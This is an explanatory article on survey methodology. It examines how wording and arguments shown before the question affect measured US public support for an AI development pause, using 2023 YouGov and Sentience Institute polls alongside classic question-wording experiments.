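# Survey Experiments on Public Support for an AI Pause: What Happens When Respondents Read Arguments First

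## How a survey experiment with arguments works

Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans many times whether they would support an AI pause, meaning a temporary halt to developing some kinds of AI. Supporters have usually outnumbered opponents and have often been a majority. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. Before answering, though, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for such a pause, out of fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". They read nothing from anyone who disagreed. We therefore can't tell from this poll alone how much of the 69% support reflects opinions people already held and how much comes from what they had just read.

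That poll alone cannot settle the matter because everyone in it read the same sentence. Researchers can learn more from a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question or text and compare the answers.

The letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests, since the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not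 mean to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. YouGov asked about "some kinds of AI development" without specifying which. The signatures are also a weaker endorsement than they appear. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec heard from 37 signatories, most of them early ones, and found that almost none had signed with much hope of an actual six-month pause.

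### The four arms

A survey experiment measures how arguments affect support for a pause by randomly assigning each respondent to read one version of a question. Each version, together with the people who read it, makes up one arm of the experiment. Because assignment is random, the arms are similar on average in age, party, prior opinion of AI, and traits the survey didn't measure. If support differs between two arms by more than chance would explain, the difference in text caused it. Comparing two separate polls with different wordings does not allow this inference, because the polls usually also differ in date, sample and earlier questions.

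A survey experiment with one argument for a pause and one against has four arms, because each argument can be included or left out. People in the bare arm read only the question. Those in the pro-only arm also read the supporters' argument, those in the con-only arm also read the opponents' argument, and those in the balanced arm read both. Comparing two arms shows the effect of the difference between them.

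| Comparison of support | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pro-only minus bare | How far the supporters' argument moves people who read nothing else |
| Con-only minus bare | How far the opponents' argument moves people who read nothing else |
| Pro-only minus con-only | How much a pollster could shift the headline by choosing which side to present |
| Balanced minus bare | The net effect of reading both sides |
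| Balanced minus pro-only | What the opponents' argument does to people who also read the supporters' |
| Balanced minus con-only | What the supporters' argument does to people who also read the opponents' |

The last two rows matter because an argument that works well alone may work badly once someone has answered it. Researchers can test for this by subtracting the effect of the supporters' argument when the opponents' argument is absent (pro-only minus bare) from its effect when the opponents' argument is present (balanced minus con-only). A result of zero means that the combined effect of the two arguments equals the sum of their separate effects.

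Many published experiments leave out an arm, and which arm is missing affects what readers can conclude. In an invented example, support is 60% in the bare arm, 65% in the pro-only arm and 60% in the balanced arm, and there is no con-only arm. The two arguments might have equal and opposite effects, in which case the con argument alone would have lowered support to 55%. The con argument might instead only rebut the pro argument and have no effect by itself, so support in a con-only arm would have stayed at 60%. Or it might be a powerful argument that the pro argument weakened, and support in a con-only arm might have been 50%. The results from the three arms fit all of these explanations equally well. The follow-up experiment that YouGov ran in April 2023 has the same limitation, because it had three wordings and no con-only arm.

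If support is 65% in the pro-only arm and 55% in the con-only arm, the pollster knows that the texts matter. But without a bare arm, the pollster cannot tell whether the pro text raised support, the con text lowered it, or both. Without a pro-only arm, a balanced result close to the bare one may mean that neither argument had an effect, or that both did and the effects cancelled out. An experiment with no balanced arm does not directly measure support after people hear both sides, as most would in a real debate.

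Even the full design cannot reveal a bias common to all four arms, because it measures only the differences between them. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, could raise support by a similar amount in every arm and go undetected. The design also cannot separate the effects of different parts of an arm's text. YouGov's original wording contained both an endorsement (the technology leaders) and a reason (the risks), so comparing it with the bare wording shows only their combined effect.

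### How large a difference has to be

Two arms will rarely show exactly the same support even if the texts have no effect at all, because chance puts slightly different people in each. The standard error describes the typical size of these accidental differences. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting a pause in two arms, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in them, the standard error of the difference is

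SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Each term under the root is the sampling variance of one arm. The two variances add because the arms contain different people, so the sampling error in one arm is independent of the sampling error in the other. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error.

Suppose 60% of people in one arm and 55% in another support a pause, with 1,000 people in each arm. The terms are 0.6 × 0.4/1,000 = 0.00024 and 0.55 × 0.45/1,000 = 0.0002475. The square root of their sum is about 0.022, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.043. The difference is 5 points, plus or minus about 4.3, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. The effect is probably not zero, but it could be too small to matter or large enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority.

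When two independent samples have the same margin of error, the margin for the difference between them is 1.41 times as large, as Franklin (2002) explains in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*. Here each arm has a margin of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 4 points, which is smaller than the 5-point difference between the arms. Readers often wrongly conclude that the arms do not differ because their ranges, 57–63% and 52–58%, overlap. The familiar advice to double the margin applies to the lead of one answer over another within a single sample, where a respondent gained by one side is often lost by the other.

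Splitting a sample makes comparisons less precise. A national poll commonly has 1,000 respondents, and dividing them among four arms leaves 250 in each. At support levels near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two of those arms is about 8.6 points. The poll would usually fail to detect an argument that moved opinion by 5 points, so a pollster could not conclude from a null result that arguments make no difference. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes roughly 2,000 people per arm. Testing whether an argument loses force once the other side has answered it requires an even larger sample, because the estimate combines the error from all four arms. With 1,000 people per arm, its margin is about 6 points.

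All these figures assume simple random sampling, which almost no poll achieves. Some groups are easier to reach than others, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the population. Weighting guards against bias but widens the margin, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin grows by the square root of that factor.

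The Annenberg Public Policy Center, for example, interviewed 1,320 adults about their attitudes to AI in June and July 2026 for its survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, but the survey's design effect of 1.67 widened the margin by a factor of 1.29 (the square root of 1.67), to 3.5 points. This is the precision of a simple random sample of about 790 people. If the same design effect applied to both arms in the invented example above, the margin on the 5-point difference would rise from 4.3 to 5.6 points and the interval would include zero. Readers may therefore overestimate the precision of a published experiment that gives only the number of respondents.

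### Asking the same people before and after

Researchers can also look for an argument's effect with fewer respondents by asking people whether they support a pause, showing them the argument, and asking again. Each respondent serves as their own comparison, which removes much of the noise from having different people in different arms. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is r, the variance of the average change is (1 − r) times the variance of the difference in averages between two separate samples, each of that size.

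The Annenberg survey shows how surveying the same people twice improves precision, although it measured change over four months of events, not the effect of reading a text. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026. The margin of error on that change was just under 5 points when comparing the two full samples, but about 3.5 points when comparing only the answers of the 1,241 people who took part both times.

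The first weakness of asking twice is that people like to look consistent. Someone who has just opposed a pause may stick to that answer after reading a persuasive argument because changing it a minute later feels awkward. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call this the "opinion anchor" hypothesis. It predicts that before-and-after designs will understate the effect of arguments. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such bias across six experiments, and many researchers adopted repeated questions because of that result.

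A much larger test came out differently. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known experiments on 13,163 US adults and randomly varied whether people answered only after the treatment or both before and after it. Asking twice shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In one of the six, which resembles a pause experiment fairly closely, respondents read either a favourable or an unfavourable message about genetically modified organisms. In the sample drawn at random from the population, support differed between these two groups by 16 points on a 0–100 scale among people who answered only afterwards, and by 13 points among people who also answered beforehand. The shrinkage was concentrated among respondents who could correctly report whether their answer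 had changed, which is consistent with people defending a first answer they remember. Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive, because the argument affects who reports correctly.

They still recommend asking twice in most research, because the standard errors fell by about half. The fall was between 31% and 48% in the three experiments that resemble an argument test, where different people read different texts. In the invented example, a 40% fall in the standard error and a 20% loss of effect would turn 5 points plus or minus 4.3 into 4 points plus or minus 2.6. The added precision is worth the smaller effect when the aim is to find out whether an argument has any effect at all. Asking twice is less suited to estimating how much of a published majority came from the wording, because respondents in an ordinary poll answer once and have no earlier answer to defend.

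### Guessing what the researcher hopes for

The other weakness is that a respondent who answers the same question before and after reading an argument can easily work out that the argument is being tested, and may oblige by moving in the expected direction. Psychologists call this bias a demand effect. It would exaggerate the power of arguments, whereas the wish to be consistent hides it. Separate arms offer some protection, since each person sees only one version and has no reason to suspect that others exist. But anyone who reads a one-sided case for a pause just before a question about a pause may still suspect which answer the pollster would like.

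Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people act on such guesses. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents, some of them recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where many workers take surveys constantly. In one experiment, respondents read a news story about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, then said whether they would allow it. The story emphasized free speech for some respondents but not for others. Before each experiment, the researchers told a random subset of respondents its purpose, sometimes including the result they expected. If respondents were trying to help the researchers, the emphasis on free speech should have had a larger effect on those who knew the hypothesis. It did not, and the other experiments had the same result.

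Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that confirmed the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the payment raised the effect by 14 points in an experiment about using force against a democracy and by about 5 in one about welfare. It made no difference in the samples from a commercial survey company. They also calculated a pessimistic case from people who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment unaided. If all of the extra effect among those people came from a wish to please, demand would inflate a typical result by 2 to 3 points. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately signalled their wishes to participants in 11 standard economics tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question with 60% support, that would be about 6 points, as an upper bound. So demand is a poor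 explanation for a 15-point gap between two wordings, but it could matter for a 3-point gap.

Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could not pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, relays researcher Gaurav Sood's objection that demand effects may be missing because participants are not paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson acknowledge this problem. People who skip a statement of the researcher's purpose probably also skip arguments about AI, so a comparison between arms measures the effect of showing people a text, which is smaller than the effect of reading it. If half the respondents skip an argument that moves its readers by 10 points, the arms will differ by 5.

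## The view that support for a pause barely depends on the arguments shown

Some researchers who have compared different wordings conclude that most Americans favour an AI pause whichever arguments they read first. After trying three versions of its question in April 2023, YouGov reported that wording "seems to have little effect here, at least for the wording tested". The following month Elsey and Moss (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, called support "robust across different framings and surveys" in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. If they are right, YouGov's first poll would have produced much the same result without its one-sided introduction, or with a rebuttal added.

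Supporters of a pause clearly outnumbered opponents in 2023 under every wording these pollsters tried. The evidence that the arguments barely changed the level of support is much weaker, because a small experiment can miss a fairly large effect.

### YouGov's three wordings

YouGov ran the follow-up partly in response to complaints about its poll of 3 April. Between 7 and 11 April 2023, it surveyed 1,000 US adult citizens online, chosen from its opt-in panel to resemble a random sample of the population. It randomly assigned each respondent to one of three wordings, all of which ended by asking about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

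People in the bare arm read only that question. Those in the pro-only arm first read the sentence from the earlier poll about the technology leaders, their open letter and the "profound risks" they feared. Those in the balanced arm read that sentence and then another, which said that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

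| Wording | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Pro-only | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Balanced | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Support for a pause was 4 points higher among people who read the supporters' sentence than among those who read nothing about technology leaders, and 3 points higher among those who also read the critics' sentence. People who read neither sentence still favoured a pause by 57% to 22%. That 35-point lead has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance cannot explain it. The majority is less certain than the lead, because the 57% has a margin of about 5 points, but it probably isn't an accident of sampling either. This result is good evidence against the simplest complaint about the 3 April poll, that the sentence about the letter had created the majority.

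YouGov limited its conclusion to "the wording tested". The balanced wording gave each side about a sentence, but it attributed the case for a pause to more than 1,000 technology leaders and the case against to unnamed critics. The critics also promised social and economic benefits without naming any medicine, job or industry that a pause would put at risk, and a more specific argument might have moved more people.

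### Effects the test could have missed

With 1,000 respondents in three arms, about 333 people read each wording. The formula for the standard error of a difference then gives the following margin for the gap between the pro-only and bare arms:

1.96 × √[ 0.61 × 0.39/333 + 0.57 × 0.43/333 ] ≈ 0.075

The gap is therefore 4 points, plus or minus about 7.5. The supporters' sentence may have lowered support by 3.5 points, raised it by 11.5, or had any effect in between. An effect of 10 points, which would be large by most standards, is consistent with these data. The comparison between the balanced and pro-only arms is just as imprecise. The critics' sentence could have lowered support by about 8 points or raised it by about 6. Weighting would widen these ranges.

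Researchers can work out beforehand how many people they need. The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. For two arms with expected support p₁ and p₂, the number of people required in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

Here d is the difference between p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard for calling a difference more than chance. The 0.84 is how many standard errors beyond that standard the true effect must lie for 80% of repeated experiments to meet it. With support of 57% and 61%, the square bracket is 0.483 and d² is 0.0016, so n is about 2,400.

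YouGov had about a seventh of that number in each arm. If the supporters' sentence raised support by 4 points, the poll had only about an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The true effect would have had to be about 10.5 points for the poll to have the usual 80% chance. "Little effect" fairly describes YouGov's estimate but is overconfident, because the result is consistent both with no effect and with a shift of 5 or 8 points. An effect much above 11 points is unlikely.

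Earlier questions in the poll may also have affected the result, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Before the pause question, the poll asked how likely humanity was to end within periods ranging from ten years to a million, and about nine possible causes of extinction, including AI. People in the bare arm had therefore just considered AI as a threat to the species, a graver danger than the letter's "profound risks", so the supporters' sentence may have added little. Some respondents had probably also seen the letter in the news. Researchers call exposure to an argument before a survey pretreatment. Both kinds of exposure would shrink the gap between the arms, which can make a persuasive argument look weak.

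The same two polls give mixed evidence on how much such prompting matters. In the 3 April poll, the question about AI ending the human race came straight after the pause question and its warning, and 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. In the follow-up, YouGov asked about extinction before mentioning a pause, and the share was again 46%, so the warning apparently did not affect answers to the extinction question.

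But naming a danger did seem to matter elsewhere in the follow-up. Before the poll had mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Concern about extinction from any cause should be at least as high as concern about extinction from one cause, so YouGov took the gap as a sign that mentioning a cause raises the concern people report.

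### A version from the critics' side

A survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks how Americans see AI, comes closest to supplying the con-only arm that YouGov left out. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 US adults from several commercial panels between May and July 2023, as a supplement to the institute's regular Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They repeated YouGov's original pause question and added a version that mentioned the open letter only to report its critics' argument about social and economic benefits.

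In a later paper on the AIMS data, Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2024) reported that 69.1% of respondents supported a pause with the original wording and 65.9% with the critics' wording.

The 65.9% figure is the share of respondents who supported a pause just after reading an argument against one, not the share who agreed with the critics. Both versions of the question end with the same sentence about supporting or opposing a six-month pause, and Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis counted everyone who somewhat or strongly supported it, as a share of all respondents. If 65.9% had agreed with the critics, the result would undermine the view that opinion is stable, because it would mean that about two-thirds of people endorse whichever side they are shown. Since a "support" answer favours the pause in both versions, the comparison cannot detect acquiescence.

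The same people probably answered both versions, which affects how the 3-point gap should be interpreted. The question list gives the two as separate items, with results for each out of all respondents. The description of the method mentions random question order but not random assignment of people to wordings. Anthis and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey did not vary its framings systematically. Other items from the survey were also asked in opposing versions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages each person's answers to three of its statements about slowing AI development, one of them phrased as opposition to regulation, so every respondent must have answered statements worded in both directions.

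If all 1,099 people answered both pause questions, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two answers. The 3.2-point gap is just larger than that. Weighting would hardly change this, because the survey's design effect was only 1.02. If each version instead went to a random half of the sample, the margin would be about 5.5 points and the gap could easily be chance.

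Asking respondents twice may also have hidden part of the effect, since people like to look consistent and the two questions end with the same sentence. If it shrank the effect by the 20% that Jordan and colleagues found, the true gap here would be about 4 points. That estimate is rough, because the pressure to be consistent could be stronger when two such similar questions appear in one survey.

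People who saw the original wording first had already read the supporters' case when they reached the critics' version, so their second answer resembles one from a balanced arm more than one from a con-only arm. In YouGov's experiment, where different people read each text, balanced and pro-only support differed by 1 point.

Combining the surveys gives a tentative estimate for the missing arm, in which respondents would read only the critics' argument. Support in YouGov's pro-only arm was 4 points higher than in the bare arm, and support in AIMS was about 3 points higher with the supporters' case than with the critics'. If both gaps held for the same population, support after reading only the critics' argument would be about the same as with the bare wording. The margin of error on that estimate is at least 8 points, and the AIMS gap comes from people who had probably read both sides. The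 estimate is a reason to expect the critics' argument to have little effect, but it is a poor substitute for testing that argument in an experiment.

### The same words at 69%, 61% and 69%

Support for a pause under the original wording has differed noticeably over time. In the poll of 3 April, YouGov (2023) found 69% in favour (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% against (9% somewhat, 4% strongly) and 18% unsure. About a week later, 61% of respondents in the pro-only arm, who read the same wording, supported a pause. This 8-point fall is twice the largest gap between any two wordings in the experiment.

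Chance could account for part of the fall, since only about 333 people answered the second time. But the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, or nearly 7 if weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the Annenberg survey, so something besides sampling error probably contributed.

One known difference is that the first poll covered all US adults and the second only citizens. This cannot explain even half of the fall. Non-citizens are fewer than a tenth of US adults, so even if every one of them had supported a pause, removing them would have lowered support only from 69% to about 65.6%.

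The passage of time could also explain the lower support in YouGov's second poll. YouGov pointed out that its first poll followed soon after the letter's release, when news coverage mostly featured the signatories, and that critics had longer to respond before the second. If support had kept falling as the letter aged, it should have been lower still by the summer, but AIMS found 69% support with the same wording between May and July. Because AIMS drew on different panels, this doesn't rule out a dip in April, but it counts against a steady decline.

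The questions before the one on a pause also differed. In the first poll, respondents had answered only one, on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In the second, they had answered the series on extinction. Support was lower in the second poll, although one might expect questions about extinction to frighten people into supporting a pause. Perhaps the list made AI look less urgent, since more respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change than about AI. Or perhaps the two polls attracted different people, since the first had three questions and the second was considerably longer. YouGov changed all of this at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the 8-point difference.

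This episode partly supports the view that the arguments matter little. When respondents were randomly assigned to different wordings, the one-sided sentence raised support by only about 4 points, compared with the 12-point gap between the original 69% and the later 57% for the bare wording. The remaining 8 points are a difference between two groups who read the same text. Support can therefore vary with the sample and the rest of the questionnaire even if an added argument has little effect, which makes it harder to justify quoting a particular number. On YouGov's figures alone, the majority in April 2023 could reasonably be put anywhere from the high fifties to the high sixties.

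### Whether the answers fit people's other opinions

The links between support for a pause and people's other views on AI are also evidence that the majority is real. If respondents had invented their answers on the spot, those links should be weak. Elsey and Moss found clear ones in their poll of 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023, which presented both sides' views and found 51% in support. People who worried more about AI, expected it to do more harm, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within 50 years were more inclined to support a pause. Those who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every demographic group Elsey and Moss examined, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ noticeably.

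In YouGov's experiment, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause under all three wordings. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure. Support should have been lower among these regular users if it came mainly from people who had never thought about AI.

These patterns show that the answers are informative, though not necessarily about a pause. Someone who is generally uneasy about AI could choose the cautious option in every question without considering what a six-month halt would involve. The AIMS figures suggest that people's feelings about AI and their support for a pause don't fully match. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought its pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain, according to the Sentience Institute's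 *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. If these were the same people who answered the pause questions, at least a fifth of them supported a pause without saying that AI was moving too fast. Some may have wanted a precaution against dangers they were unsure about, while others may have given the question little thought.

People seem to distinguish a pause from harsher measures. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected about 28 surveys from that year and concluded that most people supported pausing some AI development but did not support banning AI. This is some evidence that people don't simply agree with any restriction. However, the distinction has limits, as respondents to the AIMS supplement strongly supported bans on particular technologies, including sentient AI and very large data centres. The percentages for those bans exclude people with no opinion,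 which raises them relative to the supplement's figures for a pause.

Changing a question's wording can also change opposition without changing support, which a comparison of support alone would miss. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI policy, published results for two versions of a question on whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The Sentience Institute's report gives 72% for slowing down in both versions, but 8% preferred speeding up in one and 15% in the more detailed one. By contrast, opposition stayed between 19% and 22% across YouGov's three wordings.

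Answers to some other questions about AI vary more than support for a pause does. Monmouth University found early in 2023 that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. When Elsey and Moss asked a similar question, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. They noted several differences between the surveys that might explain the gap, including Monmouth's smaller sample and narrower choice of answers. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have sounded more frightening. The way a question describes AI can therefore affect answers, as well as the arguments shown with it, and YouGov did not vary that description in its experiment.

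A more recent paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), surveyed participants before and after they read briefing packets that differed in how much they described AI systems in human terms. The questions covered responsibility for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. They did not cover a pause, so the experiment cannot update YouGov's 2023 estimate.

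Elsey and Moss made a more limited claim than the word "robust" might suggest. They called their findings preliminary, said they held across "moderately different" framings, and thought the subject was probably new to most respondents. They also said more work was needed to ensure that such questions elicit "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions", and had begun a qualitative study of how people think about the questions.

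## The view that question wording produces the support

When an issue is new to people, they have little to base an answer on except the question's wording. Some critics of AI polls conclude that the answers largely reflect whoever wrote the questionnaire, and that another author could have found a different majority. Their best evidence predates the debate about AI. In survey experiments since the 1940s, some very small wording changes have moved answers by 20 points or more. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a long series of these experiments and published them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), which survey designers still cite.

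### Mentioning the other side

In one experiment, Schuman and Presser asked whether a serious fuel shortage would justify a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes, and 38.3% said yes. When other respondents heard the same question with "or do you oppose such a law?" at the end, 29.4% supported the law. The added words only remind people that they can say no, without giving any argument. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005) recount the experiment in *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* and suggest that people may be drawn to whichever view a question emphasizes.

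A 9-point drop would turn a 57% majority for a pause into a minority. But *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that Schuman and Presser concluded from their experiments as a whole that adding "oppose" makes "little, if any, difference" when a question already implies that people can say no. YouGov also asked whether people would "support or oppose" a pause, so its questions already reminded them that they could oppose it.

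Describing the opposing view at greater length seems to change answers little. In two national polls in 2002, Shaeffer and colleagues asked some respondents whether the government "is or is not" doing enough to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism, and read others both positions in full. The share saying it was doing enough differed by less than a percentage point between the two wordings in each poll. *Does Mentioning "Some People" and "Other People" in an Opinion Question Improve Measurement Quality?* (Yeager and Krosnick, 2012) reports eight experiments on questions that begin "Some people think" and continue "Other people think". The most popular answer drew 73% with that introduction and 74% without it.

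Offering a reason or a rival proposal can matter much more. In their review, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) found that adding a substantive alternative often changed the answers greatly, though not always. In some of those experiments the alternative arguably raised a new issue, so the two groups were no longer judging the same choice. *Effects of Presenting One versus Two Sides of an Issue* reports that adding a second side can also change how many people give an opinion, even after filter questions have screened out those who say they have none.

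This is the classic finding closest to an experiment with arguments about a pause. It gives critics good reason to expect a counterargument to change support, although the counterarguments in the YouGov and AIMS surveys moved support by only 1 to 3 points, with wide margins of error.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Changing a single verb can have a larger effect. In 1940, the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "allow" them. Donald Rugg reported the following year that 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976, when Americans had become more tolerant. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) reports that nearly 80% then opposed forbidding the speeches but only about 55% favored allowing them, so the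 gap remained, at about 25 points.

The most likely explanation is that people with no strong view say no to both questions because they want neither to ban the speeches nor to endorse them. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing* supports this account with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* adds that the two questions measure the attitude equally well, but that people with the same attitude may answer yes or no depending on the verb.

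If this held for AI, a poll asking whether the government should forbid training more powerful systems for six months would find less support for a halt than one asking whether companies should be allowed to continue. But nobody could confidently predict the difference. Kamoen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Holleman in which the gap was large on average but varied greatly between experiments, with some expected to show the opposite effect.

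The verb in a question may also affect how much an argument changes people's attitudes. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments with 655 participants, who read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Participants considering whether to forbid something moved further from their initial attitudes than those considering whether to allow it. The effect of an argument in a survey experiment may therefore hold only for the wording that the experiment used to describe the policy.

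### Agreeing with two opposite statements

Schuman and Presser tested acquiescence with a pair of opposite statements. One group read that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 59.6% agreed. The other group read that social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and 43.2% disagreed. Agreeing with the first statement expresses the same opinion as disagreeing with the second, so the two shares would have been equal if the wording had made no difference.

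A simple model gives a rough idea of how much acquiescence added. Suppose that a share t of people really blame individuals more, and that acquiescence adds a points to agreement with either statement and takes the same number from disagreement. Then

t + a = 59.6 and t − a = 43.2

so a is 8.2 points and t is 51.4%. A pollster who used only the first statement would have reported that three in five Americans blamed individuals, when the public was close to evenly divided.

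Some people agree by default when a question is unfamiliar or they are unsure of the answer, according to *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. The paper draws on six surveys and finds that this tendency sometimes inflates estimates of political beliefs by 40 or 50 points. Many respondents in 2023 had probably never considered an AI pause, so they may have agreed by default too.

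But the effect of acquiescence varies between questions, so a pollster can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Schuman and Presser called their chapter on it "The Acquiescence Quagmire" because the effects were less clear-cut than they had expected. In 12 Dutch experiments on how readers rate texts, Kamoen and colleagues found that for five of 13 pairs of adjectives, people were more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one, which is the opposite of acquiescence.

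Acquiescence is a particular danger in agree-disagree questions, which state only one position. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) found that answers to these questions were less reliable than answers to questions whose options describe the thing being judged, such as "good" or "bad" for a question about quality. A pause question that asks whether people "support or oppose" the policy falls somewhere between the two types, because it names both answers but describes only one policy.

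### A 39-point gap between two AI polls

On AI itself, critics can point to the two polls from early 2023 whose questions about AI were worded quite differently. In one, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and in the other, 48% did.

The Monmouth University Poll (2023) first told respondents that AI meant machines carrying out "decision-making and thought processes similar to humans", sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves". Its next question began, "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". This wording presented AI as something scientists had yet to build, even to respondents who had recently used a chatbot. 9% chose more good than harm, 41% chose more harm than good, and 46% chose about equal amounts.

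Rethink Priorities modelled its question on Monmouth's but left out the reference to thinking computers and gave respondents more degrees of good and harm to choose from. It found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% more harm than good, and 19% an even balance.

The difference in answer options explains only part of the gap. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman reviewed, explicitly offering a middle answer raised the share choosing it by 10 to 49 points, so Monmouth's short list of answers may partly explain how many people it found in the middle. Schuman and Presser found that a middle option drew proportionately from both sides. If that happened here, the polls should agree once the middle group is left out, but 18% of Monmouth's remaining respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 61% of Rethink Priorities'. Even if the 27 extra points in Monmouth's middle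 group had all come from optimists, Monmouth's share of optimists would rise only from 9% to 36%.

Another Monmouth question shows how unstable the 9% was. Later in the same interview, 34% said that machines able to think for themselves would help people's quality of life, while 56% said they would hurt it. The description of AI was much the same, but this question was about quality of life rather than society as a whole, and it had no middle answer. Pessimists were still in the majority, but the share of optimists was nearly four times the earlier 9%.

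The polls differed in more than wording. Monmouth telephoned a random sample of 805 adults in January, while Rethink Priorities recruited respondents online in April through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and adjusted the results to match the population. When the two polls asked nearly the same question about a federal agency to regulate AI on the model of the Food and Drug Administration, 55% of Monmouth's respondents and 70% of Rethink Priorities' were in favour. If samples, methods and dates can produce a 15-point difference on nearly identical wording, critics can't attribute all 39 points to the description of AI. Rethink Priorities' respondents were also keener to regulate AI, so they weren't simply friendlier to it.

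Monmouth's results hardly changed when it kept its wording the same. In 2015, 11% of respondents expected more good than harm, and the share was almost the same eight years later, despite progress in AI and the arrival of ChatGPT. Critics can say that respondents were reacting to the unchanged phrase about thinking computers, but someone who trusts the poll can equally say that it measured a settled dislike of machines that think.

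### What people take "AI" to mean

Respondents may answer the same question differently if they picture different things. On 30 October 2025, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", a statement it took from an Ipsos poll. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. According to Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, most had pictured generative tools such as ChatGPT, while others had thought of voice assistants, search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

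The more important difference was whether people had considered effects on society. Among those who mentioned only effects on individuals, such as finding information or saving time, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who mentioned any effect on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The 31-point difference in agreement is well outside its margin of error of about 9 points.

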